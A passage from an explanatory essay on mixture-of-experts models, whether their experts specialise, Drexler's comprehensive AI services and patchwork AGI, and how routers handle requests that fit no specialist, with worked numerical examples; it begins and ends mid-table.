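| 0 | 0.10 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 52% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 58% | 94% |
| 3 | 1.20 | 66% | over 99% |
| 6 | 1.90 | 82% | over 99% |

A's small lead gives it more of the credit on the +2 case, so that case pulls A's answer more strongly than the −2 case does, and the lead grows. A got that lead by chance, and if the starting answers had been swapped, it would have ended up with the −2 case.

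Jacobs and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, the weighted average of the experts' squared errors, which worked, but less well. In this example, it would adjust the worse expert more on each case, so the first update would return both experts to zero. Only the gate's slight preference would separate them later.

Their test used recordings of 75 people saying four vowels, roughly those in "heed", "hid", "hod" and "had". Each expert could draw only one straight line through a plot of two resonant frequencies of the voice. At first all the experts moved towards the same line, the best one for a single expert handling all four vowels, but then they diverged. In the run the paper describes, one expert handled "heed" and "hid", and two others divided "hod" and "had" between them because the border there is slightly curved. A person listing the tasks would probably not have split that pair. Hinton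 explains in his notes that the aim is to group cases that one simple rule can handle, even if they don't look alike.

Mixtures of four and eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data to train, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them classified 90% of the test vowels correctly, so the learned division halved the training time without improving accuracy.

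### The "what" and "where" experiment

The vowel experts divided a single task. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) applied an earlier modular design to two tasks that people would consider separate, recognising an object and locating it. Jacobs and Jordan repeated the experiment with competing experts in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*.

A simulated retina showed one of nine objects in one of nine places, and a separate signal indicated whether to report the object or the place. The system had three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units. Hidden units are the intermediate neurons that let a network compute more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Reporting the place was easy enough to learn without them. In every simulation, the expert with no hidden units learned to report the place and a larger one learned to report the object, even though one of the larger experts could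 have learned both tasks, or the two larger ones could have learned one each.

This is an impressive allocation, but the gate's only input was the signal that named the task, so it had to learn which expert suited each task, not that there were two tasks. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found on another vowel problem that the kind of division a system learns depends strongly on the gate's input, so whoever chooses that input influences the division.

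In a second experiment, Jacobs and Jordan gave the system less information. A simulated robot arm had to follow a path while carrying various loads, and the gate received each load's identity but not its mass. The six experts came to divide the loads into groups such as light, medium and heavy, although nobody had supplied those categories, and the system learned faster than a single network.

### Sparse routing in language models

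A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token in many successive layers. In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, a layer has its own experts and router. The router scores every expert using the token's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point. It selects the few experts with the highest scores, even if none of them handles the token well, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token.

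The main attraction is that these models need less computation. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, credit Shazeer and colleagues (2017) and later work with showing that they can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters on each input. A developer can get that saving even if no expert has a job that a person could describe. These layers have also gone back to blending the experts' outputs, so the experts selected for a token can again make up for each other's errors, which the 1991 loss was designed to prevent.

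In every run of the vowel system, all but two or three experts ended up with almost no weight. This problem matters more in large models, which also tend to settle on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, so developers often add a *load-balancing* penalty for uneven use.

This penalty can work against specialisation by topic. If a training batch contains only legal documents and the penalty requires even use of 64 experts within the batch, the router has to spread legal text across all 64. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove for a simplified router that the penalty suppresses the influence of whatever the hidden states have in common, which in this batch would include being legal text. They suggest this explains a 2025 finding by Qiu and colleagues, whose models used the same experts for every topic when the penalty applied to small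 batches.

Mixtral, an influential open model released in December 2023, showed little specialisation by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think this is probably because its developers made it by converting an existing undivided model. Many newer models send text from different subjects to noticeably different experts, but researchers disagree about what those experts do.

### What the experts specialise in

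Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, make the best case that experts have describable jobs. They gave a language model the 20 passages on which an expert had its largest effect and asked for a one-sentence description. Another language model then used the description to judge 20 new passages, half of which had activated the expert. Most experts scored above 0.8 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. (Saying yes to everything would score 0.67.)

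The jobs were usually much narrower than a school subject. One expert in the model OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and a third continues patent and legal documents. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote sentences designed to activate each of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the intended expert was among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. An expert picked at random from the layer's 64 would be among those eight about an eighth of the time. They report that the experts stayed inactive on 80% of sentences meant for other experts, but this is weak evidence, because OLMoE leaves 56 of the 64 inactive for every token.

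Lasy and colleagues also examined OLMoE and found much less clear specialisation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into simpler features, most of which a person can describe. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and assigned each feature to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, its features should fall into one cluster. On average, they fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 16.6 for random sorting. The experts are more coherent than chance, but most seem to have a collection of unrelated small jobs.

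Lasy and colleagues argue that it is efficient for one expert to handle unrelated subjects, because subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Jacobs and colleagues separated subtasks to avoid interference, but the same aim can also lead a system to assign unrelated subtasks to one expert.

The two results are probably compatible. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages where it had the most effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked at what predicts its selection in general. An expert could have one conspicuous function and many minor ones, and a one-sentence label could describe the first accurately but omit the rest.

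Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that topics do matter, but at the level of individual neurons. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of expert neurons in each layer that contributed most to a given kind of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The neurons selected for medical text were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects.

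Format mattered as well as subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with ordinary text on the same subject, the overlap averaged 35%, compared with more than 60% within either format. A hospital manager would be unlikely to divide medical work by format.

A practical test also suggests that the expert is not the natural unit. Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the expert neurons from GLM-4.7-Flash, choosing them across all the experts. The resulting model scored 2.9 percentage points higher over eleven tasks than one produced by a method that removes whole experts.

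*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialisation is much rarer than people think. The researchers grouped the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine subject areas and found that the same two to five experts in a layer dominated in nearly all of them. In the layers they highlight, these "standing committees" took between 30% and 70% of the routing weight. Disabling the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer.

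The test format may partly explain the committees. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing at the last token of each prompt, which may be the same for every subject in a multiple-choice test, and Zhou and colleagues found that a shared format leads to shared neurons. Wang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the damage from disabling the committees with the damage from disabling other experts. Still, every subject uses grammar and question words, so it would be unsurprising if a few experts handled them across all subjects.

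Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick doubt that anyone can interpret the routing pattern directly. The router's scores are weighted sums of the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states go to similar experts. Explaining the experts therefore means explaining the hidden states, which nobody can yet do well. They found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt do not predict the ones it uses while writing the answer. Different models that answered the same mathematics question shared about 60% of their expert use, no more than for entirely different questions.

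### Training for experts with names

Developers can push training towards categories that people recognise. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes a small model (559 million parameters) whose router compares each token with a learned reference point for each of 256 experts. In one layer, some experts specialised in weather, education or law, and others in possessives, superlatives or verbs of causing. An ordinary router with the same training loss and the same schedule for the number of active experts produced similarly coherent groups, so the reference points were not the reason for the specialisation.

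Even here, the list includes both subjects and grammatical features. A legal sentence with a possessive belongs in two categories, so someone who wanted a legal specialist could not take only the legal expert.

### Learning or extracting one narrow skill

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) is about both the difficulty of taking one part of a network without the rest and whether a network can learn a narrow skill without learning others first.

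The tasks are artificial and use strings of bits, which are 0s and 1s. In each of four simple tasks, the network has to determine whether four particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Each task uses different bits, and the network has to find out which ones matter. The composite task is to determine whether all 16 bits together contain an odd or even number of 1s.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it in two billion examples, even though they saw five times as many composite examples. This is probably because a network that has already learned the simple tasks only has to combine four answers. Consistent with this, networks with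 two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 against 19).

The "broad" training here covered four closely related tasks, all of them prerequisites for the fifth, so the result does not show that good specialists have to start out as generalists. A developer who knew the prerequisites of a skill could train on those and still end up with a fairly narrow system. But nobody can list the prerequisites for, say, recommending treatment from a patient's history, and training on almost everything is one way to be sure of including them. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

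To study extraction, they trained small networks on two unrelated families of these tasks. They then removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore performance on the first family with a short retraining. If the two skills had used separate neurons, the second would have disappeared, but some of it could often still be recovered. The result depended on the random starting values, and in some networks the skills separated cleanly. Further training on the first family, with a penalty that drives all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, solved the problem in these small networks. They could then remove more neurons, and the second skill did not come back.

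Michaud and colleagues then tried to extract a Python specialist from Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters. In one version, they removed the half of the neurons and the fifth of the hidden-state dimensions that seemed least important for Python, then retrained the model on Python files until its error returned to the original 1.3. A model with the same amount removed at random had an error of 1.301 after the same amount of retraining. Removing the least important parts helped at first but hardly mattered after retraining, so they found no sign of a separate set of Python neurons.

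This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers' quick estimate of importance agreed well with direct measurement for neurons (correlation 0.80) but hardly at all for hidden-state dimensions (0.05), so part of the careful cut was close to random. They also didn't check whether the Python models had lost their other abilities. A small model that is good at Python is useful, but people who want narrow systems for safety need to know what else it can do.

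For a given model size and amount of Python data, pruning the general model gave better results than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. So the most efficient way to produce a specialist in the experiment was to start with a general model, as long as someone else had already trained it.

### Why a learned division is weak support for assigned jobs

Drexler counts mixtures of experts as evidence for building AI out of many services. They show that training can divide work without a person's help and that the division can save a great deal of computation. But a plan in which every component has a known job needs more than that. The imaginary hospital has a list of jobs, while OLMoE's closest equivalent is a list of labels that another model wrote afterwards, which Herbst and colleagues recommend treating as tentative summaries. Nor could anyone buy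 or certify "closes brackets in LaTeX" as a separate service, because the expert works only on hidden states that the rest of its network produces.

Better tools may narrow this gap. Herbst and colleagues found that experts were easier to describe in models that use a smaller fraction of them per token, and Michaud and colleagues' work on small networks shows that adding a penalty during training can sometimes make skills separable. But a developer who uses such methods to create experts for particular jobs has to decide what those jobs should be, and that list can leave out a case or a duty, just as the hospital's can.

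## Could a growing set of narrow services cover every task?

Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that an incomplete list of components can keep growing, and that AI systems can do much of the work of extending it. He calls the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is something an AI system does for a person or another system, such as translating a sentence or designing a circuit, and developing new services is itself a service. Drexler calls the set "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning that it gets closer and closer to covering everything, but he doesn't claim that it will ever be complete.

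Eric Drexler argued that a set of services that can extend itself to any task already amounts to general intelligence, so people could have the benefits without building a single agent that can do anything and pursues goals of its own. He was responding to a common view in AI safety at the time, that general intelligence would arrive as such an agent.

### Why Drexler expects many specialists

Drexler begins with human organisations, such as a chemical company that needs people who know organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects at the same time, because little in one depends on the others. Their daily work is also mostly separate, and a manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of what each knows. In Simon's terms, the company's knowledge is nearly decomposable. Drexler expects the same of AI,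 and adds that a single system doing all four jobs would have to reproduce the division internally, where it would be harder to see.

He also expects the work to be divided finely. Methods for designing computer chips differ from methods for designing aircraft structures or synthesising molecules, and combining diverse subsystems into one design requires other methods still. He treats the degree of division as a matter of convenience. Smaller components make it easier to find faults and to see what the system is doing.

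The analogy with people overlooks that the chemist and the accountant, though they trained separately, had both already learned to read, calculate and deal with other people. Drexler's later writing accommodates this shared base better. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, a post from June 2025, he describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles with specialised domains branching off it. He also admits that in 2019 he "had no idea" how strong and general language models could become, which is close to the complaint in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*.

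The same post makes an economic case for specialists. The cost of training a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model needs more tokens and more computation per token. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one.

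However, they would also need more data. Under the same scaling rule, each of the 100 models trains on a tenth as many tokens as the large model, so together they use ten times as many. If they all learn from the same text, much of the extra capacity stores the same things repeatedly. If they learn different things, somebody has to find ten times as much useful text. Drexler says his figures cover only computation, and he attributes the limited results of specialisation so far to other costs.

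### Services as tiles

Drexler imagines a *task space* in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers the tasks it can do, and a broader service is a larger tile. A gap between tiles is a service that nobody has developed yet.

He thinks the picture is useful even if nobody builds such a map, but he also suggests building one. Neural networks already represent images, sentences, molecules and products as *vectors* (lists of numbers), and training places similar things near each other. Developers could train a system to place tasks and services in the same space, and a router could then send each task to the nearest service.

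The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the three numbers in each vector measure how much a task involves images, medicine and written language. The task is to find a fracture in a wrist X-ray, and its vector is (4, 3, 0). All the vectors in this example have length 5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 25.

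| Service | Vector | Top of the fraction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reader | (3, 4, 0) | 4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0 = 24 | 0.96 |
| Prescription checker | (0, 4, 3) | 4×0 + 3×4 + 0×3 = 12 | 0.48 |
| Contract translator | (0, 0, 5) | 4×0 + 3×0 + 0×5 = 0 | 0 |

The router picks the chest X-ray reader, which may never have processed an image of a wrist. Three numbers are too few to capture the difference between chest and wrist images. Real systems use up to thousands of numbers, and Drexler would include the kind of task, its domain, narrower details of the domain (his examples include urban, desert and Martian scenes), the form of the output, and conditions such as speed or safety requirements.

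More dimensions also make a high score more informative. In three dimensions, half of random pairs of vectors score above 0.5 or below −0.5. In 1,000 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs score between −0.06 and 0.06, so a score of 0.5 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

Searching such a space is fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. But a shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, while someone who needs a wrist X-ray read might not be able to tell that the router chose the wrong service.

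### From a gap to a new service

Drexler has two fallbacks for a task that no existing service covers. The first is *metalearning*, in which a system that has practised learning many tasks learns a new one, usually from less data than it would otherwise need. Drexler pictures it as a large tile with a delay, because the first person who needs the missing service has to wait while it is trained. Someone also has to supply the data and computing power for the training. After that, the service is available like any other.

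When metalearning can't handle a task, the second fallback is automated AI research, which can search for new network designs, training methods and data sets. It covers a still broader range of tasks but requires still more resources. It can also improve the metalearning system, so that fewer future tasks need this fallback.

If this works, a gap in coverage only delays a task. In the earlier example, a patient has free gas under the diaphragm, and the hospital's only scan reader checks for pneumothorax. Several things have to go right for the fallbacks to help this patient.

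A search for the nearest service always finds one, however distant, so the router needs a cut-off beyond which it treats the task as uncovered. Even a good cut-off would fail here, because "Check this chest X-ray" is very close to what the pneumothorax reader does, and only someone who looks at the image can tell that the patient needs something else. Drexler suggests recording how well each service performs on each task and training the vectors so that distance predicts performance. That should work well for common tasks, but such records are scarcest for the tasks that fall in a gap.

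The task then needs a specification. Drexler acknowledges that the fallbacks need a fuller one than an existing service does, but he doesn't think it has to be formal, since translation systems work without a formal definition of good translation. In his design for an engineering service, one component discusses the request in ordinary language and another turns it into technical requirements. Models of human approval and disapproval add considerations the user forgot to mention.

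This would probably catch many ordinary omissions. It is less reassuring for unusual tasks, where a model of what people generally want has the least evidence to draw on. Testing can also miss an omission, as it did with Dietterich's two-door robot.

Finally, training a new service requires enough time and data. In 2019 Drexler estimated that a machine capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second could train the image and speech recognition systems of the day in hours, and translation systems in weeks, given abundant data. That is fast compared with training a person, but too slow for a patient with a perforated bowel. The data may also not exist, especially for a rare condition.

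*Orchestrating Intelligence* is more optimistic about speed, suggesting that AI systems could take hours instead of months to identify a missing specialist, create its training data, train it and connect it to the others. Drexler limits this to cases where "performance metrics are good and risks are low". Good metrics require examples with known answers, and the people who can judge those answers mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not in AI companies. He expects AI assistants to help these experts build specialist models themselves.

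The fallbacks are most useful for gaps that recur and tasks that can wait. A service developed after the first patient with free gas could help the second, but for the first patient the hospital needs something that already works, such as a radiologist.

### How fast combinations outrun tiles

The number of gaps also matters, because each one takes time and money to fill. Suppose that five attributes describe a task, as in Drexler's list above, and that each has ten possible values. That makes $10^5$, or 100,000, kinds of task. If 500 services each cover 100 kinds with no overlap, they leave half of the kinds uncovered. If each service covered 100 kinds chosen at random, about 61% would be uncovered. A sixth attribute with ten values would multiply the number of kinds by ten, and the same 500 services would then cover at most 5%.

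Drexler's report suggests several replies, though it doesn't work through a calculation like this. One is that services can be broad. A service that covers 100 kinds of task might handle every value of two attributes while the other three stay fixed. The table shows what happens as services become broader.

| Attributes a service handles in full | Kinds of task it covers | Services needed to cover all 100,000 |
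|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1 |

Broadening every service by one attribute increases coverage as much as building ten times as many services. But it also makes the services less narrow, and the service in the last row is a generalist.

He could also point out that many of the 100,000 combinations will never come up, while a few will come up constantly. Suppose the second most common kind of task arises half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If the 500 services cover the most common half of the kinds, they handle 94% of requests, far more than half.

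The other 6% of requests are a problem for the fallbacks, though. Out of a million requests, about 57,000 fall in gaps, spread over 50,000 kinds of task, so each uncovered kind comes up about once. Building a new service is worthwhile if many later users share the cost, but here there may be only one user and almost no data. Clustering makes gaps rarer, but those that remain are the least worth filling one at a time.

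The strongest reply is that a task doesn't need its own service if several services can divide it between them. If each attribute can be handled separately, ten components for each of the five attributes, or 50 in total, cover all 100,000 combinations. Ootani's two specialists needed so few examples for the same reason. Drexler expects high-level services to work mainly by delegating to narrower ones.

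The reply holds only if the attributes don't interact. The right dose of a drug for a pregnant patient with kidney disease may not follow from the usual adjustments for pregnancy and for kidney disease. When attributes do interact, the combination needs its own service or a component that can handle both together. So coverage probably depends less on the number of services than on how far tasks can be split into independent parts, which nobody has measured for the economy as a whole.

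### Specialists made on demand

In *Model of Models*, Howell (2026) tested something close to Drexler's first fallback, with almost no delay. One network, called a *hypernetwork*, reads a few examples of a task and outputs the weights of a small specialist network for it, which needs no further training. The specialist can then answer many questions without rereading the examples, whereas a model that learns from examples in its prompt has to process them each time.

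Howell compared this method with several alternatives. The score for liver disease is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen healthy person.

| Task | Specialist made on demand | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a sine curve from 10 points | error 0.005 | 0.171 for a method that retrains a network on the points |
| Detect liver disease from blood tests, 16 examples | 0.966 | 0.967 for TabPFN, a leading model for small data tables |
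| Identify a tumour type from gene activity, 5 examples per type | 99.8% correct | 100% for a model that rereads the examples |
| Predict text after reading 512 bytes of a document | 14% of the possible gain | 100%, by definition, for a model that keeps the 512 bytes in view |
| Solve ARC puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 0% | none run |

In the first row, both methods had the same number of training tasks. With more training, the hypernetwork's error fell to 0.0004. On the blood tests, the specialist took milliseconds per task, compared with about 600 milliseconds for TabPFN, so the specialist's main advantage was speed at nearly the same accuracy.

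The method performs poorly in the last two rows. On text, the share of the gain was 14% with a base model of 5 million parameters and 11% with one of 15 million. Letting the hypernetwork output a much larger set of adjustments raised the share only to 21%. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. The system solved 11.5% of new puzzles that used rules from its training, but none of the evaluation puzzles, which used rules it had not seen.

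A smaller test is more informative about gaps. All the sine curves in training had the same frequency and varied only in height and position. When Howell raised the frequency by between 50% and 100%, the specialist's error rose to 8.2, compared with about 4 for answering zero every time. The method that retrains on the points also did badly, but its error was less than half the specialist's. Howell calls the hypernetwork's failure confident wrongness, because it produces a specialist for any task, even one far outside its training, and gives no warning. Drexler's first fallback could therefore have its own gaps, and a task in one of them has to be recognised as such before it can reach the second fallback.

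Howell also proposes predicting where the method will work by finding how many examples it takes for the error to nearly stop falling. The number was between one and 12 for the tumour, blood, sine-curve and shape-drawing tasks, and the method won or tied on all four. For text and ARC, the error never levelled off, and the method lost. This would be a useful test for a gap, since a task that a few examples can define also takes little work to specify. But the rule is based on six tasks in one small study, and the largest language model had only 15 million parameters. Larger systems may well do better on text and puzzles.

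### Could general ability appear in the network first?

In Drexler's account, people develop most services deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues consider a less planned route, in which general ability first appears as a patchwork AGI, spread across a network of limited agents rather than contained in a single model. Nobody would have to design the whole network, and people might not notice at first that it had become general.

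Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report produced by four agents. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts figures such as revenue, and a third writes code to analyse trends. The fourth assigns the work and combines the results. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single member can.

Dividing a problem is often harder than this example suggests. An extracted revenue figure is either right or wrong, so someone can check it without seeing the finished report. The agents also differ mainly in the tools they can use, and one agent with all of those tools might do just as well. The example still shows how combining existing services can provide a new capability without building another service.

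Some tasks that no service seems to cover may only need a combination of existing services that nobody has tried. Tomašev and colleagues note that a better system for assigning work could suddenly make the whole network much more capable, even if every agent stayed the same. Shared communication standards would make this more likely, since they let agents find and use each other's skills.

Their main argument for expecting such networks is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough, which creates demand for specialists. A market could also help to find gaps, because customers who can't get a task done give others a reason to offer a new service. That works when the customer knows what is missing, but the patient with free gas under the diaphragm wouldn't know to ask for the service they need.

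People can also fill gaps. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it hired human experts for narrow tasks or physical work, as long as the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. For tasks that come up only once, hiring a person may be cheaper than training a new service.

It would be difficult to tell whether a network of AI systems was general. Tomašev and colleagues propose checking whether it routinely solves tasks that no single member can, over a wide enough range of subjects. They offer no experiment in which this happens, so their idea remains a hypothesis. Their case also rested partly on the limits of single models. They wrote in December 2025 that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but agents now often finish tasks that take a day or more.

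*From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to superintelligence, which might come from many AGI agents working together, for example as a fully automated company. These agents would already be general, so the example gives little support to the claim that narrow services can cover every task.

### What Drexler proposes now

Drexler's essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* sums up about two years of posts on his site *AI Prospects*. He still holds that intelligence is a resource, not an entity, and that people can direct very powerful AI without building an autonomous agent to run everything. But his emphasis has moved from covering a task space to organising large projects. In his scheme, several AI models propose competing plans, and people choose among them with advice from other models. Specialised systems then carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets and authority. People revise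 the plan when monitoring reveals problems.

He compares this to a space programme, which can reach the Moon although no one person understands all of it. The comparison suggests that an organisation could also find gaps by watching the results and correcting what goes wrong, instead of relying on a router to recognise an uncovered task in advance. This suits projects that can survive a few mistakes.

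*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a sympathetic reader, says that Drexler's writing is meant to show people what they could build, and is not quite a prediction or a prescription. It also lists questions that he mostly leaves open, including what happens when people want autonomous agents anyway, and what to make of the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can afford.

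General models have a clear role in his current account. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes generality as a speciality, in which large models interpret the request, track the context and delegate to smaller models. One of his examples is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model coordinates 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. A general model like this could detect that no tool fits a request, whereas a search for the nearest vector would need a good cut-off to do so.

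This makes broad coverage more plausible than it was in the 2019 report, but in large part because a generalist model coordinates the specialists. Relying on that generalist is in tension with one of Drexler's safety proposals, which is that developers could limit what the coordinating model knows by filtering its training data, and let it consult outside specialists when necessary. He thinks such a model mainly needs to ask the right questions. But it has to know something about a subject to realise that none of the specialists can handle a case, and the more its developers remove, the more often it is likely to send a case to the wrong specialist without noticing.

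## What happens to a case that fits none of the categories?

Drexler's fallbacks for an uncovered task can start only after something detects that no service covers it. Routers often fail to detect this, partly for simple geometric reasons.

### Regions that no classifier accepts

Suppose a hospital has three programs that calculate drug doses for children. Developers trained program A on patients aged 0 to 4, program B on ages 3 to 7 and program C on ages 10 to 14. Each program has a classifier that decides whether a patient belongs to its age group. The classifier's score is 2 minus the number of years between the patient's age $x$ and the middle of the range, and it accepts the patient if the score is above zero:

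$$s_A = 2 - |x-2|, \qquad s_B = 2 - |x-5|, \qquad s_C = 2 - |x-12|$$

Both A and B accept a child of three and a half. No program accepts a child of eight, who falls between B and C, or an adult of 30.

*Linear Models for Classification*, a chapter of Bishop's 2006 textbook, shows how a similar problem arises with straight boundaries on a plane. A designer with three classes might train one classifier to separate the first class from everything else, train another for the second class, and leave the remainder to the third. The two boundaries cross, so some inputs fall in both of the first two classes. Training a classifier for every pair of classes and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because for some inputs each class gets one vote.

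Bishop's solution is to give each class a score and choose the class with the highest. If the scores are linear, each class has a single connected region, and together the regions fill the space. This works well when every input belongs to exactly one class, which Bishop calls the most common scenario. But some of the hospital's patients fall outside the three age groups. The rule still sends the eight-year-old to B and the adult to C, although neither program can treat the patient it receives.

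A router that uses softmax, the formula from the mixture of experts, has the same problem, because some program always gets the largest weight.

| Patient's age | Score A | Score B | Score C | Programs that accept | Largest softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −6.5 | A and B | 50% each for A and B |
| 8 | −4 | −1 | −2 | none | 71% for B |
| 12 | −8 | −5 | 2 | C | 99.9% for C |
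| 30 | −26 | −23 | −16 | none | 99.9% for C |

The adult gets the same weight as a 12-year-old, who is in the middle of C's range. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number $c$ to all of them changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{s_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{s_i}}{e^{c} \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For anyone aged 12 or over, C's score is 7 points above B's and 10 above A's. All three scores are far below zero for the adult, but the weights depend only on the differences between them. An 80-year-old patient would also go to the program for adolescents, with a weight of 99.9%.

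### What it costs to let a router refuse

The simplest remedy is a confidence threshold. If the router refuses every patient whose largest weight is below 80%, it correctly refuses the eight-year-old. It also refuses the child of three and a half, whom two programs could have treated, and it still accepts the adult.

Another remedy is to add a "none of these" class. If this class always has a score of 0, it gets 66% of the weight for the eight-year-old and almost 100% for the adult, while C still gets 88% for the 12-year-old. This works so well only because a score of 0 marks the edge of every range in this example. A trained system has to learn the extra class's score from examples that fit none of the other categories, and no set of examples can include every such case.

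Designers can also add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, which compares each case with the training data before it reaches the router. This comparison is easy when the only input is an age. With a scan made of millions of numbers, the designer has to decide which differences matter. If the designer chooses badly, the detector might reject ordinary scans from a new machine and accept a familiar-looking scan that shows an unfamiliar disease.

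All of these remedies miss some *out-of-scope* requests, meaning those that no component covers, and wrongly reject some valid ones. Suppose a router receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are out of scope. Without a check, it misroutes all 500. A check that catches 60% of them and wrongly rejects 3% of valid requests leaves 200 misrouted. It also rejects 285 of the 9,500 valid requests, so nearly half of its 585 rejections are mistakes.

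This check prevents 300 misroutings but needlessly refuses 285 valid requests, which is worthwhile if a misrouting does at least as much harm as a needless refusal. If only 100 of the 10,000 requests were out of scope, the same check would prevent 60 misroutings and refuse 297 valid requests. A misrouting would then have to be about five times as harmful as a refusal to justify the check. Checks for rare gaps are therefore the hardest to justify, even though some of those gaps are dangerous.

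A general model can reduce the harm from refusals by taking the refused requests. *ADAPT* (2026) compares the highest specialist score with the median and sends the request to a general service if the difference is below a cut-off, which depends on the number of specialists. The method assumes that off-topic requests score about equally badly with every specialist. It would fail on the 30-year-old, because C's score is 7 points above the median, just as it is for a 12-year-old. The test used exam questions as the valid requests and everyday requests, such as banking queries, as the off-topic ones. These are much easier to tell apart than two chest X-rays.

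*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a system that saves computation by using a general language model only for some requests. A small classifier handles the requests it can classify with high confidence. It passes the others, with its top few candidate categories, to the language model, which chooses one or answers "out of scope". To train the language model without collecting any out-of-scope requests, the researchers took ordinary requests and offered only wrong categories, so that "out of scope" became the right answer. The language model cannot correct the classifier's high-confidence mistakes, because it never receives those requests.

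### Requests that nobody planned for

For a long time, public tests of these classifiers could hardly measure the problem. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) observed in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* that existing data sets had a category for every example, so they built the data set now known as CLINC150. It contains 22,500 requests to a digital assistant in 150 categories, such as transferring money or requesting holiday leave, and 1,200 requests that fit none of them.

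The out-of-scope requests resemble the others in style and often in topic. The assistant can send a text message to the user's mother, for example, but it can't create a contact for her. Some came from crowd workers who tried to write a request for a particular category but wrote one that fit none. Workers wrote others in response to prompts about topics on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 categories had to check them.

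Larson and colleagues tested three remedies: an extra class, a threshold, and a first stage that only decides whether a request is in scope. The table gives their results for BERT, a small language model that classified valid requests best. The last two rows come from *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026), which repeated the test with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model given only a list of the categories.

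| System | Remedy | Valid requests classified correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | extra class, 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
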